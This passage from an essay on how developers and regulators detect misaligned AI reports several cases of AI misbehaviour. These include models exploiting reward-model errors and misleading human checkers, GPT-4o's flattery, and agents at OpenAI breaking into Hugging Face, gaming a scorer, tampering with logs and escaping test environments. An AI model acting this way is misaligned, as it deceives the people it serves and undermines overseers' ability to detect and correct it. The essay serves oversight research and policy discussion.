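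One reader pointed out that companies already write long specifications for chatbots, and another thought current systems were fairly easy to align this way. Byrnes distinguishes reliability in familiar conditions from robustness in new ones. For example, a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track may nearly always fail in cold rain. A third reader suggested that if 99.9% of AI systems were aligned, they could keep the others in check. That might work if the systems failed independently, but copies of one model are likely to fail in the same situations.

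Byrnes also doubts that gradual progress solves the problem. He writes that people who fear a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere gain little reassurance from first testing one a tenth as powerful. This analogy assumes that the smaller bomb gives no hint of what the larger one will do, and Shah and Barak dispute the equivalent assumption about AI. Byrnes's point about specifications and models is stronger because it holds whether or not there are early signs. Without a model that makes precise predictions, developers can easily miss a small discrepancy, or notice it and not know whether it matters.

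### Whether fixes go deeper than the symptom

If developers do see a problem, they may fix only its visible effects. Shah told Wiblin, the podcast's host, that DeepMind mostly deals with safety problems after release by using filters outside the model. Changing the model itself is harder, because it has to satisfy perhaps 100 requirements and a safety change can damage something unrelated. He added that filters can't solve everything. A filter may well prevent the harm, but the model still has the tendency that caused the problem.

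Shah also said that a model's tendency to misbehave can change considerably between versions, because small differences in the later stages of training can have large effects. He therefore wants developers to test for this tendency before each release if their case for safety depends on the model being well behaved. This is a problem for Barak's argument, because bad tendencies may not grow smoothly from one version to the next, even if abilities do.

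A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters how developers check a fix. Suppose that half of all fixes remove the cause of a problem and the other half only hide the symptom. If developers repeat the test that first revealed the problem, the model will pass either way, so there is still a 50% chance that the cause remains. Now suppose they use a different test, which would expose a hidden cause 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that the cause remains is

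(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 29%

After three independent tests of this kind, it would be about 6%. Developers can therefore learn a lot about a fix from several good tests that they did not use to design it. Yudkowsky's worry is, in effect, that they won't have such tests for the most dangerous failures.

Barak asked what evidence from current AI would make his critics less worried. One reader replied that models should pass almost every safety test within their abilities. Models did not meet that standard in early 2026. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which describes work mainly with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, reports that AI systems sometimes made up nonsensical excuses for stopping a task early. It was hard to tell whether the systems believed the excuses. These are small failures of the kind Shah predicted, and an ordinary user could notice them.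 But an excuse that convinced the user would not have appeared in the account.

### Searching for a planted objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic and its collaborators, is the closest thing to a planted-error study of an AI system's goals. Developers often train a model with a *reward model*, a program that scores its answers, and these programs make systematic mistakes. The researchers taught a model about a number of such mistakes, most of them invented, and trained it to exploit some of them. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. The model also exploited mistakes it had learned about but hadn't been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

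Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data. The fourth team could only ask the model questions and read its answers, and it didn't find the objective.

The experiment had only four teams, too few to reliably estimate how often such audits succeed. The teams also knew they were taking part in an auditing exercise, and the training data contained documents describing the mistakes. A developer's staff would normally have no such hints. Every team received a model with something wrong with it, so the experiment didn't measure false alarms. Still, the results suggest that people can find a hidden objective if they have enough access and a reason to look, and that outsiders who can only talk to a model may be at a serious disadvantage.

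### Checking answers and code

Most human checking of AI is more routine, such as reading an answer and deciding whether to accept it. Training can make this harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared models before and after training that rewarded answers people would approve of. The training did not make the models better at the tasks. But when people had only a few minutes to check each answer, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and by 18 points for programming problems. In signal detection terms, the wrong answers had become harder to distinguish from the right ones.

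Warning people about AI errors may not be enough. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included judging its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice was all correct. The trial had no group without AI, so part of that gap may reflect the loss of good advice on three cases. But doctors who had caught the errors could have ignored them and relied on their own judgment.

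People may also learn less about work that AI does for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The quiz tested what they had learned in one session, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers lose their skills.

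The amount of code to review is a separate problem. Faros AI, a company that sells tools for tracking software teams, reported in 2025 that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes and spent 91% more time on reviews. These teams may differ in other ways, but the result is plausible because somebody has to read the extra changes.

Engineers have more code to review as AI writes more of it. Suppose engineers who spent an hour a day reading new code begin to produce 20 times as much. Reading it all at the same speed would take 20 hours a day, so they would have to read much faster, skip most of it or let AI review it. An AI reviewer has an advantage over the observers of Mackworth's clock because it never gets bored. But if it is a copy of the model that wrote the code, it may miss the same problems.

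### A launch that felt slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts and angry impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of what happened, reports that the update had done well in automated tests and that a small trial suggested users liked it. Some expert testers who talked to the model before the launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

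The testers had noticed and reported a problem that they could not yet diagnose. Their warning failed when managers had to weigh a vague impression against favourable numbers. Boisjoly had faced the same difficulty when NASA asked him to quantify his concern about cold O-rings. But OpenAI has not said how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so their false alarm rate is unknown.

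What happened next supports Shah. Users complained within days, and OpenAI first changed the model's instructions and then restored the previous version. It also looked for the cause. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company therefore did more than treat the symptom, although restoring an old version doesn't show that it knows how to train a model that never flatters. OpenAI also promised to block launches over concerns like the testers', even when the numbers look good.

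All of this was possible because millions of people could see the failure, OpenAI could reverse it, and the model did nothing to prevent the reversal. Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect any of these conditions to hold for a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a test of their hacking ability. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents had done. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and it worked on the investigation with a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research.

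The investigation covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. About 1,200 agents were working in separate computing environments, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents had a general way of cheating on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

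Four hours is very little time to detect cheating. A person who checked the agents' work once a day, at a time unrelated to when the cheating began, would have had only a one-in-six chance of looking in those first four hours. There was more time to stop what followed, but the attempts to tamper with the logs threatened the records an observer would need. The trouble continued after 13 July. OpenAI says that on 19 July, five agents built on the work of others to get into the company's research computers.

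The agents left readable signs, since investigators could later study their written reasoning. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes one agent that called another's activity malicious and took no part in it. Such a refusal protects people only if someone learns of it. A company could have software search for passages like this and alert staff at once, much as the CONCERN system turned nurses' notes into a coloured dot. The company would also need someone with the authority to halt the test at any hour, including overnight.

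There have been other cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. So smaller failures have come first, as Shah predicted, and people have found many of them. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate what motives led to the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. Those investigations could help settle whether companies are correcting the causes or only blocking each new way of cheating.

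Investigators would need good access to do this. A reader objected in a separate LessWrong comment that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms for the investigation. The reader wanted an independent body to have the kind of access the NTSB has after an air accident.

### Outsiders with access

Shah told 80,000 Hours that he would rather have outside auditors study a company in detail than have the company make public promises, because it can drop them. Two developers have since let outside auditors in. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff had received access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for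 delays.

The auditing game suggests that this kind of access could make a large difference. The assessors work outside the teams that build the models, so they have less reason to defend an earlier explanation or a launch date. They can warn the company and the public, but neither announcement gives them the power to stop a launch. Frances Kelsey, by contrast, could keep thalidomide off the market by refusing to declare the application complete. The assessors also depend on the company's continued cooperation.

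### Protection for staff

Employees see more of a company's work than a few assessors can. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees who report a serious danger, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees need reasonable grounds to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give whoever made the report monthly updates on their response.

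The monthly updates address a common reason people stay silent, the belief that reporting won't change anything. But the law's protection is narrow. An engineer in another department might be the first to notice a problem, as Freund was with xz, and someone who has only just noticed a problem can rarely name a specific danger. A company that wants early warnings would have to welcome reports that fall well below the legal threshold.

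### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard its output and stop it. Under the article, they should also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The trial with doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone will not protect them from this bias, so companies should test their overseers with known errors.

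For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Requiring them to do this separately is important, because nurses in the children's hospital did most of their required double checks but almost never did them independently.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

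Article 14 would not have required anyone to watch the agents at OpenAI. It covers AI in particular high-risk uses, and the Act largely exempts research and testing that a company does before putting a system on the market. Separate rules in the Act require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Those rules mostly let the developer decide who watches a model during training and internal testing, and whether that person can stop the work.
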